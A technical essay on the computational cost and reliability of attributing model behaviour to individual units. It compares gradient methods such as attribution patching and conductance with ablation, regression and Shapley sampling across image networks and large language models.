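With the computation that Neuron Shapley used, conductance could have covered about 3.8 million images, three times the size of ImageNet's training set, which weakens the case for having used only 100. Even one truncated ordering takes 192,000 passes, nearly 13 times as many as the entire conductance run. Neuron Shapley found more damaging filters, but the comparison does not show which method finds them better for a given amount of computation.

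### Measured running times

Counting passes does not predict running time exactly. In their test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues timed each method on Google Colab, which runs code on Google's machines.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Conductance, 100 steps | 1,083 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 564 |
| DeepLIFT, default version | 15.3 |
| One gradient times the difference in activation | 13.8 |
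| DeepLIFT, basic version | 13.7 |

Ten times as many steps took only 1.9 times as long. If the time consists of a fixed overhead plus a constant time per step, the overhead was about 506 seconds and each step took about 5.8 seconds, so most of the 564 seconds for ten steps was overhead. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that their code processed the steps for one image at a time, and that better batching would make it faster. Without the overhead, ten steps would have taken about a minute, roughly four times as long as the single gradient. DeepLIFT's large lead in this test is therefore due more to the code than to the method.

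Shapley sampling can also be quick on a small problem. Ancona and colleagues took 4 to 22 seconds to score one layer of VGG16 on one Titan X GPU, using 100 small CIFAR-10 images and five samples per unit. At that rate, all 13 convolutional layers would take at most about five minutes. They note that this is much slower than the other scores they tested but negligible compared with the time needed to train the network. Most of the difference from the 21 hours for Inception-v3 comes from using five samples instead of 3,000. Five samples were enough to prune VGG16 well, although they would leave individual scores very noisy.

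*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses truncated orderings with a bandit rule, run on a single A6000 GPU. The method trains a ResNet-18 on a series of tasks and freezes the filters that matter most for each one, so that the network does not forget it. This requires a new set of Shapley values after every task, and the paper tests series of up to 50 tasks. Its confidence intervals assume normally distributed averages, which removes the Bernstein term that alone would require 70,000 samples in TMAB-Shapley. As printed, however, the rule keeps sampling any filter whose distance from the k-th largest mean is smaller than its error bar. For the k-th filter that distance is zero, so the rule never stops sampling it, and in practice something else must end each run.

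For COAR, the regression on random ablations, Shah and colleagues report the number of ablated models instead of a time.

| Network | Units | Random ablations | Ablations per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 200,000 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 100,000 | 1.8 |

The vision transformer is an image classifier built like a language model. In the two language models, each unit is a row of a weight matrix, except that Phi-2's rows are grouped in blocks of ten because the model is so large. Larger networks had fewer ablations per unit, partly because the smaller networks had more than necessary. On ResNet-18, using a fifth as many ablations lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects only from 0.70 to 0.65.

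Every ablated model also has to process every input that gets its own scores. Shah and colleagues scored GPT-2 on 1,000 short stories, which took 200 million forward passes, and Phi-2 on 500 questions, which took 50 million. They then fit a separate regression for each story and question, and the pass counts don't include that computation.

### A budget for an 8-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Suppose someone wants to score all of them on 1,000 prompts, each 100 tokens (words or word fragments) long.

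EleutherAI gives the cost of a forward pass as two operations per parameter per token, so one prompt takes

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100 = 1.6 × 10¹² operations.

A recent data-centre GPU can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI measured utilisation rates between 0.3 and 0.75 for most networks. At a rate of 0.4, the GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one forward pass takes 0.004 seconds.

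| Method | Forward passes | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4,000 | 16 seconds |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 16,000 | 1 minute |
| Conductance, 50 steps | 151,000 | 10 minutes |
| Leave-one-out | 459 million | 21 days |
| Regression, 1 million random ablations | 1 billion | 46 days |
| Truncated Shapley, 3,000 orderings with 128 prompts each | 17.6 billion | 2.2 years |

The gradient methods score at least two prompts in the time leave-one-out takes to test a few neurons. The Shapley figure assumes that the model collapses after losing a tenth of its neurons, as Inception-v3 does. If the model kept working to the end of each ordering, the same run would take 22 years. A company with 1,000 GPUs could finish the truncated version in a day, but few people would use that much compute to rank neurons for one behaviour.

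The estimate of 2.2 GPU-years may also be too low to rank neurons as precisely as in Inception-v3. The model has 27 times as many units as Inception-v3, so its average score is 27 times smaller relative to the total. If the variance of each neuron's samples is also 27 times smaller, keeping the same relative error requires 27 times as many orderings, or about 60 GPU-years. Finding a few neurons with very large scores would take much less compute.

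The gap grows again when each neuron counts as a separate unit at every position in the text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 × 10⁹ such units on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching takes one forward pass per unit. At the speed assumed above, each pass takes 0.36 seconds, so testing every unit on a single pair of prompts would take about 31 GPU-years. Attribution patching scores all of them in about 1.4 seconds. Sampling 3,000 truncated orderings on the same pair would take roughly 9,000 GPU-years.

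Kramár and colleagues also propose two corrections to attribution patching, both of which need more compute. One recalculates the attention weights when their inputs change, instead of relying on the gradient, and takes less than two forward passes. The other repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, so that effects of opposite sign are less likely to cancel. For a model with 32 layers, this adds 32 backward passes, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results. In the 8-billion-parameter example, the corrected scores would take between two and a half and five minutes instead of 16 seconds.

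Someone who distrusts the gradients can still use them to choose which neurons to ablate. Testing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons one at a time on all 1,000 prompts takes a million forward passes, or just over an hour. This filters out neurons the gradients ranked too high, but it cannot recover important ones ranked below the top 1,000.

### What narrows the gap

Scoring larger units reduces compute most for ablation. In Chinchilla, treating a neuron as one unit across all 1,024 positions cuts the 31 GPU-years to 11 days. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scoring the 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks instead of the neurons leaves only 1,056 units. Leave-one-out on 1,000 prompts then takes a little over an hour, and 3,000 full orderings with 128 prompts each take 19 days. Sampling therefore becomes practical for whole layers, where Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates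 to be less reliable than for neurons or heads, because changing a larger part of the model has a less linear effect.

Restarting from a middle layer saves less. Ablating a unit does not change the layers before it, so Ancona and colleagues run only the layers after the one they are scoring. If the units are spread evenly and all layers take the same amount of computation, this saves about half of it. This also works when an ordering mixes units from all layers, if there is enough memory to store the activations from the previous measurement.

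Averaging over prompts can take much less compute than scoring each prompt separately. Kramár and colleagues test a regression-like method that draws a new pair of prompts for every random ablation, so the compute needed no longer grows with the number of prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter example, a million ablations would take about an hour instead of 46 days. However, differences between prompts add noise, and the method produces a single average ranking.

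Shapley sampling could use a different ordering for each prompt. For the same number of passes, 128 orderings with one prompt each give a more precise average than one ordering with 128 prompts, because they also vary which other units are missing. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether the model has collapsed, so the orderings would need a fixed stopping point.

Running either method in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. Different machines can handle different orderings for a Shapley estimate, or different inputs and path steps for a gradient-path score. Ghorbani and Zou's cluster would have made either method finish 100 times faster.

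### When memory limits gradients

A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so the computer has to store them. As *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) explains, the memory this takes grows with the depth and width of the network and with the batch size. Ablation needs only forward passes, which can discard most activations once the next layer has used them. Ancona and colleagues point out that this allows larger batches, which usually make better use of a GPU.

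For the 8-billion-parameter model, storing a two-byte activation for each feed-forward neuron takes about 0.9 megabytes per token. A 100-token prompt needs 92 megabytes, far less than the 16 gigabytes the weights occupy. But a 100,000-token prompt needs 92 gigabytes for these activations alone. That exceeds the 80 gigabytes on many data-centre GPUs, though a forward pass on the same prompt could still fit.

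The usual way to save memory is to store the activations of only some layers and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This adds at most one forward pass per step, so 50 steps of conductance would take about 201 passes per input instead of 151. Leave-one-out would still need 458,753. Limited memory is therefore rarely a reason to choose ablation for scoring every neuron, although ablation can be the better choice for a short list of units or when the software running the model doesn't support gradients.

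## Applying both kinds of score to language models

Sampling Shapley values for every neuron of an 8-billion-parameter model would take years of GPU time. Researchers have therefore applied the method to larger units, such as attention heads and experts, which number in the hundreds. Gradient-path methods can score millions of neurons, but researchers have to check the scores against the effects of real ablations.

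### Shapley values for heads and experts

Held and Yang looked for harmful attention heads in XLM-R and had only 144 heads to score. They fine-tuned the model only on English examples, once to judge whether one sentence follows from another and once to label parts of speech. For each language, V was the accuracy on 512 examples. They ablated a head by setting its output to zero.

Held and Yang's method, Shapley Head Pruning, changes TMAB-Shapley in two ways. It stops removing heads in each ordering once half are gone, instead of waiting for accuracy to collapse, so the scores measure a head's effect in a network that is at least half intact. Its bandit rule also sorts heads by sign instead of rank. Once a head's confidence interval lies entirely above zero, the head is probably not harmful and needs no more samples. Finally, Held and Yang remove the heads whose intervals lie entirely below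 zero.

They compared this with removing heads at random and with removing them by a gradient score that Michel and colleagues used in 2019. Each method removed the same number of heads, between four and nine for sentence pairs and 18 for Chinese parts of speech.

| Heads removed | Sentence pairs, average change over 15 languages | Chinese parts of speech, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% |
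| Lowest Shapley values | +1.6 points | 62.6% |
| Smallest gradients | +0.4 points | 48.9% |
| Random | −3.5 points | 55.3% |

Chinese was the most extreme case, and even removing heads at random helped there. Shapley pruning improved results for six of the 13 languages in the part-of-speech test. In the other seven, no head had an interval below zero, so none were removed.

The comparison is weaker evidence against gradient scores than it appears, because the score it tests uses only the size of the gradient. A harmful head with a strong effect gets a high score and stays in the network, while the lowest-ranked heads have little effect either way. Gradients also have a sign, though Held and Yang present the sign as an advantage of Shapley values. Gradient times activation, with the sign kept, would have been a fairer comparison.

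In a second test, they removed all the heads one by one in order of rank and averaged the accuracy over every stage. Shapley Head Pruning was 0.6 points ahead of the gradient score, 1.6 ahead of Shapley values from plain sampling and 5.8 ahead of random removal. With 44% of the heads left, its lead over the gradient score was 12.2 points. Plain sampling may have averaged a point below the gradient score because its estimates were noisier. But unlike the truncated version, it also gives as much weight to networks with few heads left as to nearly intact ones.

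Held and Yang report 3.27 × 10¹⁶ operations for Shapley values and 3.33 × 10¹⁴ for gradients, a factor of 98. Unless the gradient run used far more data, the real factor must be much higher. If both methods used the same 512 examples and each gradient took as much computation as three forward passes, 98 times the computation would allow only about 294 measurements of V, or four orderings of 72 removals each. But their confidence bound includes a term of about 10.2/t after t samples, so a head with a Shapley value of −0.005 needs more than 2,000 samples before its interval can lie below zero. Their running time also suggests a higher factor, since they report several days on one RTX 2080 Ti, a GPU that could perform 3.27 × 10¹⁶ operations in under an hour at full speed.

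Mixtral-8x7B is a far larger model, but it has only 256 experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. Dixit and colleagues computed the experts' Shapley values on nine simple tasks, which were three kinds of arithmetic, recognising each of five languages, and naming capital cities. In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them. In later layers, the scores correlated strongly only between tasks of the same kind. One expert in the first layer dominated on every task. Removing it cut the average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

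Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to remove experts on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of the problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much. The model solved none of the problems after the top 40 were removed. The arithmetic scores therefore also identified experts that mattered for word problems. However, the test compared only the two ends of the ranking and did not include random removal or another scoring method. Ablating each of the 256 experts in turn, which takes only 257 evaluations of V, might also have found the dominant expert.

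Another way to make sampling practical is to keep the units small and use a small network. Vahedifar and colleagues did this with ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters and 4,800 filters in its standard form. They used the scores for continual learning, freezing each task's highest-scoring filters before the network learned the next task.

With ImageNet split into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3% accuracy when it had to choose among all the classes, compared with 38.4% for NFL+, the best rival that stores no old images. The paper's table of computing requirements gives the network's accuracy as 39.4% in what appears to be the same experiment, which would cut its lead from 2.9 points to 1.0. When the network was given the task each image came from, its lead was 6.5 points. Training took 47 hours, 24% more than the 38 hours for NFL+, and used almost the same memory.

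Vahedifar and colleagues credit the choice of filters for their method's performance, because it also beat WSN, another method that freezes a sub-network for each task. On CIFAR-100, with half of the network available to each task, their method reached 79.8% accuracy and WSN reached 64.0%. But WSN selects individual weights during training, so the methods differ in more than how they score importance. Ranking the filters by conductance instead, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the Shapley values contribute.

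### The largest effects in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues came closest to directly comparing gradients with random ablation in language models. They tested models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the units with the largest effects. Each unit is either a neuron or the query, key, value or output of an attention head, at a single position in the text.

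One test prompts Pythia-12B for the country that Barcelona is in. The alternative prompt names Beijing instead. A neuron's true effect is the size of the change in the log-probability of "Spain" when that neuron alone takes its value from the Beijing prompt. The model has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons each, and each neuron is counted once for each of the prompt's seven tokens, so there are about 5.2 million neurons to rank.

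Each method first produces a ranking. Kramár and colleagues then go down the list, ablating one unit at a time, until they have found the K units with the largest true effects. The total cost is the passes spent on the ranking plus the passes spent on checking, so even a perfect ranking takes K passes. The definitions of the methods fix part of this cost. For the single most important neuron in the Barcelona test, with a backward pass counted as two forward passes, it works out as follows:

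| Method | Passes to make the ranking | Passes to reach the top neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | none | 1 |
| Random order | none | 2.6 million on average |
| Blocks of 2,270 neurons | 2,270 | up to 2,270, if its block comes first |
| Attribution patching | 4 | the neuron's rank |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 76 | the neuron's rank |

The block method replaces the activations of a whole group at once and then searches the groups with the largest effects. It can fail if positive and negative effects within a group cancel. The GradDrop correction requires an extra backward pass for each layer.

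The usefulness of gradient methods depends on how high they rank the important units. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching needed significantly fewer passes than every method that relied on ablation alone, and that their corrected version, AtP*, did better still. Most of the remaining passes went to finding a few units that the gradients had ranked much too low, so finding 90% of the top units took considerably fewer passes than finding all of them. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated texts, even though replacing an activation is a much less precise change in that case.

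Subsampling, one of the losing methods, is closely related to Shapley sampling. It replaces the activations of a random set of units, with each unit included with probability p, and records the change in the output. A unit's score is the average change when it is in the set minus the average change when it is not. This is nearly the same as COAR with a share p of the units ablated, so averaging the scores over all values of p from 0 to 1 would give the Shapley value, apart from the sign.

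Suppose units interact only in pairs. Let cᵢ be the effect of replacing unit i alone, and σᵢⱼ the extra effect of replacing i and j together. Kramár and colleagues prove that the expected score is then

cᵢ + p × Σⱼ σᵢⱼ.

Under the same assumption, the Shapley value is cᵢ + ½ Σⱼ σᵢⱼ, because p averages one half. For example, two heads may be redundant, so that replacing either one alone changes nothing and replacing both changes the output by 1. Each head then has a true effect of 0 by the study's definition. Subsampling with p = 0.05 gives each a score of 0.05, and the Shapley value of each is 0.5. Kramár and colleagues treat the interaction term as a bias, but someone who plans to remove both heads would want a score that includes it.

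The choice of target therefore favours gradients, because attribution patching is a straight-line estimate of cᵢ, and neither cᵢ nor the gradient detects a dormant backup. The results are strong evidence that gradients find large single-unit effects with the least compute. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of removing many units together. For that case, Shah and colleagues found that averaging over random ablations predicted the damage better than single ablations did.

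Noise would also be a problem for subsampling, whatever the target. Suppose p is 0.01 and a neuron's effect is a tenth of the spread in results between random sets. That effect would take about 90,000 passes to reach three standard errors. Even with that many passes, about 14,000 of the 5.2 million neurons would reach the same threshold by chance if none had any effect, and each would need checking. With a few hundred heads, there would be about one false alarm or none.

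### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why attribution patching had ranked some units too low. The first is saturation in attention heads. A head compares a query from one position with keys from others, then converts the results into weights that add up to 1. When a single key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends.

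For example, suppose a key's position on this curve is 8, where its weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.00034. Replacing the key moves the position to −2, where the weight is 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 10 × 0.00034, or 0.0034, which is too small by a factor of about 260. The key could therefore drop from the top of the ranking to the middle.

The solution is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For each changed query or key, one multiplies the true change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square of the length by using the fact that when one key's weight changes, the others keep their proportions. In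 the Barcelona test, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention units.

The second cause is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small.

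GradDrop recalculates the scores once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. In a model with 36 layers, suppose the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.01 as before. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by 35 instead of 36 to allow for the unit's own layer, so the new score is

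(1.00 + 34 × 0.01) / 35 = 0.038.

This is still below 0.10 but nearly four times the original estimate. The score no longer approximates the true effect. Its only purpose is to move the unit far enough up the list for someone to check it.

In the Barcelona test, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Cancellation is therefore a good explanation for these two. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

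Cancellation usually depends on the exact wording of the prompts, so GradDrop is less useful when scores are averaged over many pairs of prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend both corrections for a single pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### A check on 5,120 heads

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) applies the gradient estimate to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to test whether attention heads whose activity resembles human brain recordings are also the ones the model relies on. After three solved examples, the model had to complete a pattern of words, such as three repeats of a word, a different word and three more repeats.

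To measure a head's effect, they took its average output on normal prompts, inserted it into prompts with a scrambled pattern and recorded the rise in the probability of the correct answer. Measuring all 5,120 heads this way takes more than a thousand times as many passes as the gradient estimate. The measured and estimated effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983. The two rankings shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

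The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. The two correlations are compatible because the Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few heads with large effects, while rank correlation counts every head equally. Most heads had little effect on the task, so small errors in the gradient could change their order. Attribution patching was therefore good for choosing this model's most important heads, but poor for choosing which thousand to delete first.

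Pinier and colleagues also removed heads in groups. In Llama-3.1-70B, setting the top 125 heads (2.4% of the total) to zero reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. For 16 other models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, they ranked the heads by the gradient estimate alone. On average across all 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

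So a ranking built from estimates of single-head effects can identify a group of heads whose joint removal severely damages the model. It may not be the most damaging group of that size, since the score doesn't measure what each head does when others are missing. Pinier and colleagues did not include a Shapley ranking of the same heads, which would have been a useful comparison. Of the studies described here, only Held and Yang's compares Shapley values with a gradient score on the same parts of a language model. It scores heads rather than neurons, and it takes the gradient at a single point rather than along a path. None of these studies compares sampled Shapley values with gradient-path scores for individual neurons in a language model.

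### Searching for interactions between heads

Single-unit scores cannot represent the case where two heads substitute for each other and a third works alone. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fit a model of the interactions instead and use it to choose which heads to remove. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw random sets of heads, keeping each head with a probability of one half, and measure V for each set.
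2. Train a collection of decision trees to predict V from the list of intact heads.
3. Extract the strongest individual effects and interactions from the trees.
4. Search for the set of heads, of a chosen size, that this simplified model predicts will perform best.

The third step describes V by a Fourier transform. The coefficient of a group T of heads is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| V(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S of intact heads. The Shapley values follow from these coefficients:

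φᵢ = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|,

where the sum runs over the groups T that contain i and have an odd number of members. Groups of even size drop out completely. This explains the earlier example of two neurons that help only when both are present or both are absent. Their individual coefficients are 0 and the coefficient of the pair is 1/2, so the Shapley values are 0 even though the pair determines the whole result.

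With 96 heads there are 4,560 possible pairs and 142,880 triples, far too many to estimate separately from a few thousand measurements. Butler and colleagues rely on two regularities: only a few interactions matter, and the smaller parts of a strong interaction usually have strong effects too. In tests on words and image patches, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also strong. Decision trees are good at finding such interactions because they build them up by splitting on one unit at a time.

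The same property is a weakness in the example of the two matching neurons, where splitting on either one alone gives no improvement, so there is no basis for starting a tree with either. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method does much worse when the parts of a strong interaction have only weak effects themselves. It is better suited to ordinary backup heads, each of which also has some effect of its own in a half-ablated network.

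They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions on American history. They took three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle or end of the model, which gave 96 heads to choose from. V was the accuracy on 120 questions, and they measured it for 5,000 random sets of heads. This took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU.

The main comparison method was LASSO, a regression on the same 5,000 measurements that gives each head a single score. It is close to COAR with half of the heads ablated. The other method drew 5,000 random sets of heads of the required size and kept the best set. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both on the remaining 111 questions, in all three groups of layers and at every number of heads retained. This consistency matters more than any single difference, because an accuracy of 60% on 111 questions has a standard error of almost five percentage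 points.

This comparison isolates the value of interactions well because both methods learned from the same ablations. Butler and colleagues did not test Shapley values or gradients on heads, so how ProxySPEX compares with them there is unknown. Choosing heads with attribution patching might give a worse set, but it would take far less computation than the 600,000 forward passes required for the 5,000 measurements.

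Butler and colleagues also report that interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, account for more of the variation in deeper layers. Their ablation method may create some of these interactions. After setting some heads to zero, they scale up the remaining outputs in that layer to compensate, so if half of the heads are missing, the outputs of the others are doubled. A head's effect then depends on how many other heads in its layer are missing, which creates interactions within the layer even if the heads are otherwise unrelated. The scaling is the same at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain why interactions account for more of the variation in deeper layers.

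### Screening with gradients, then ablating

For models with millions of neurons, a practical compromise is to use gradients to choose candidates and ablation to test them. The procedure that Kramár and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Score every unit by attribution patching, with corrections if necessary.
2. Sort the units by the size of their scores.
3. Ablate the top units one at a time and replace each estimate with the measured effect.
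4. Ablate random sets of the remaining units to estimate how large an effect the screening could have missed.

The final check uses subsampling to put an upper limit on the largest missed effect, a task that suits it better than ranking. A statistical test for each remaining unit compares the results with and without that unit, and the tests together give the limit. Kramár and colleagues calculated such limits for the units outside the top 1,024, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. The check takes relatively little compute when averaged over many prompts, because every random set can use a new pair of prompts. The limit is reliable only if effects roughly add up, since the comparison includes interactions between units.

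Han and colleagues instead tested their candidate neurons as a group. They had used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the alternative prompts and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

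The tasks in other domains serve as a control, showing that removing just any 0.1% of highly ranked neurons wouldn't do the same damage. But testing neurons as a group gives little information about each one. Even if half of the neurons on a list were useless, removing the other half could still cause the whole drop. Someone who needs a short list has to test the neurons separately or in smaller groups.

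Averaging over prompts can hide a unit at either stage. Kramár and colleagues saw a few units that responded to only one name. If a unit has an effect of 1 on 4 of 120 prompt pairs and none on the rest, its average is about 0.03, so it may fall below the cut-off even though it is essential for those four pairs. Saving the scores for each prompt before averaging would reveal the unit without extra passes.

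Testing neurons one at a time can also miss a collapse that requires several removals. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after they silenced one neuron, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three. They interpret this as a sudden transition that happens only when the whole group is silenced. The sequence alone can't establish that, because the third neuron might have caused the collapse by itself. Silencing the third neuron alone, and then with each of the others, would distinguish the two explanations.

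Backup units are the hardest to detect. A dormant backup scores low on both the gradient and single ablation, so it fails the screening and would also fail the verification. The check on random sets won't reliably find it either, because small sets rarely include both the backup and the unit it replaces.

Repeating the screening can help find backup units. After finding the main units, one ablates them and recomputes the gradients in the damaged model, where the backups are now active. In the three-unit network with output c(a + b − ab), the gradient for B is c(1 − a), which is 0 when A is intact and 1 when A is ablated. Repeating the screening takes only a few more passes per pair of prompts. Gong and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-2 small using ablation, which separated eight previously identified backup heads from most of the other heads.

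The gradients don't identify A as the unit to ablate. A and B are equally good substitutes, so both have a gradient of zero and neither appears on the first list. Ablating the top-ranked unit, C, stops the network altogether, and a second round of gradients again gives zero for A and B. Random ablation doesn't need a first candidate. An ordering that removes A before B and C gives B credit, so sampling can still find units that repeated screening misses.
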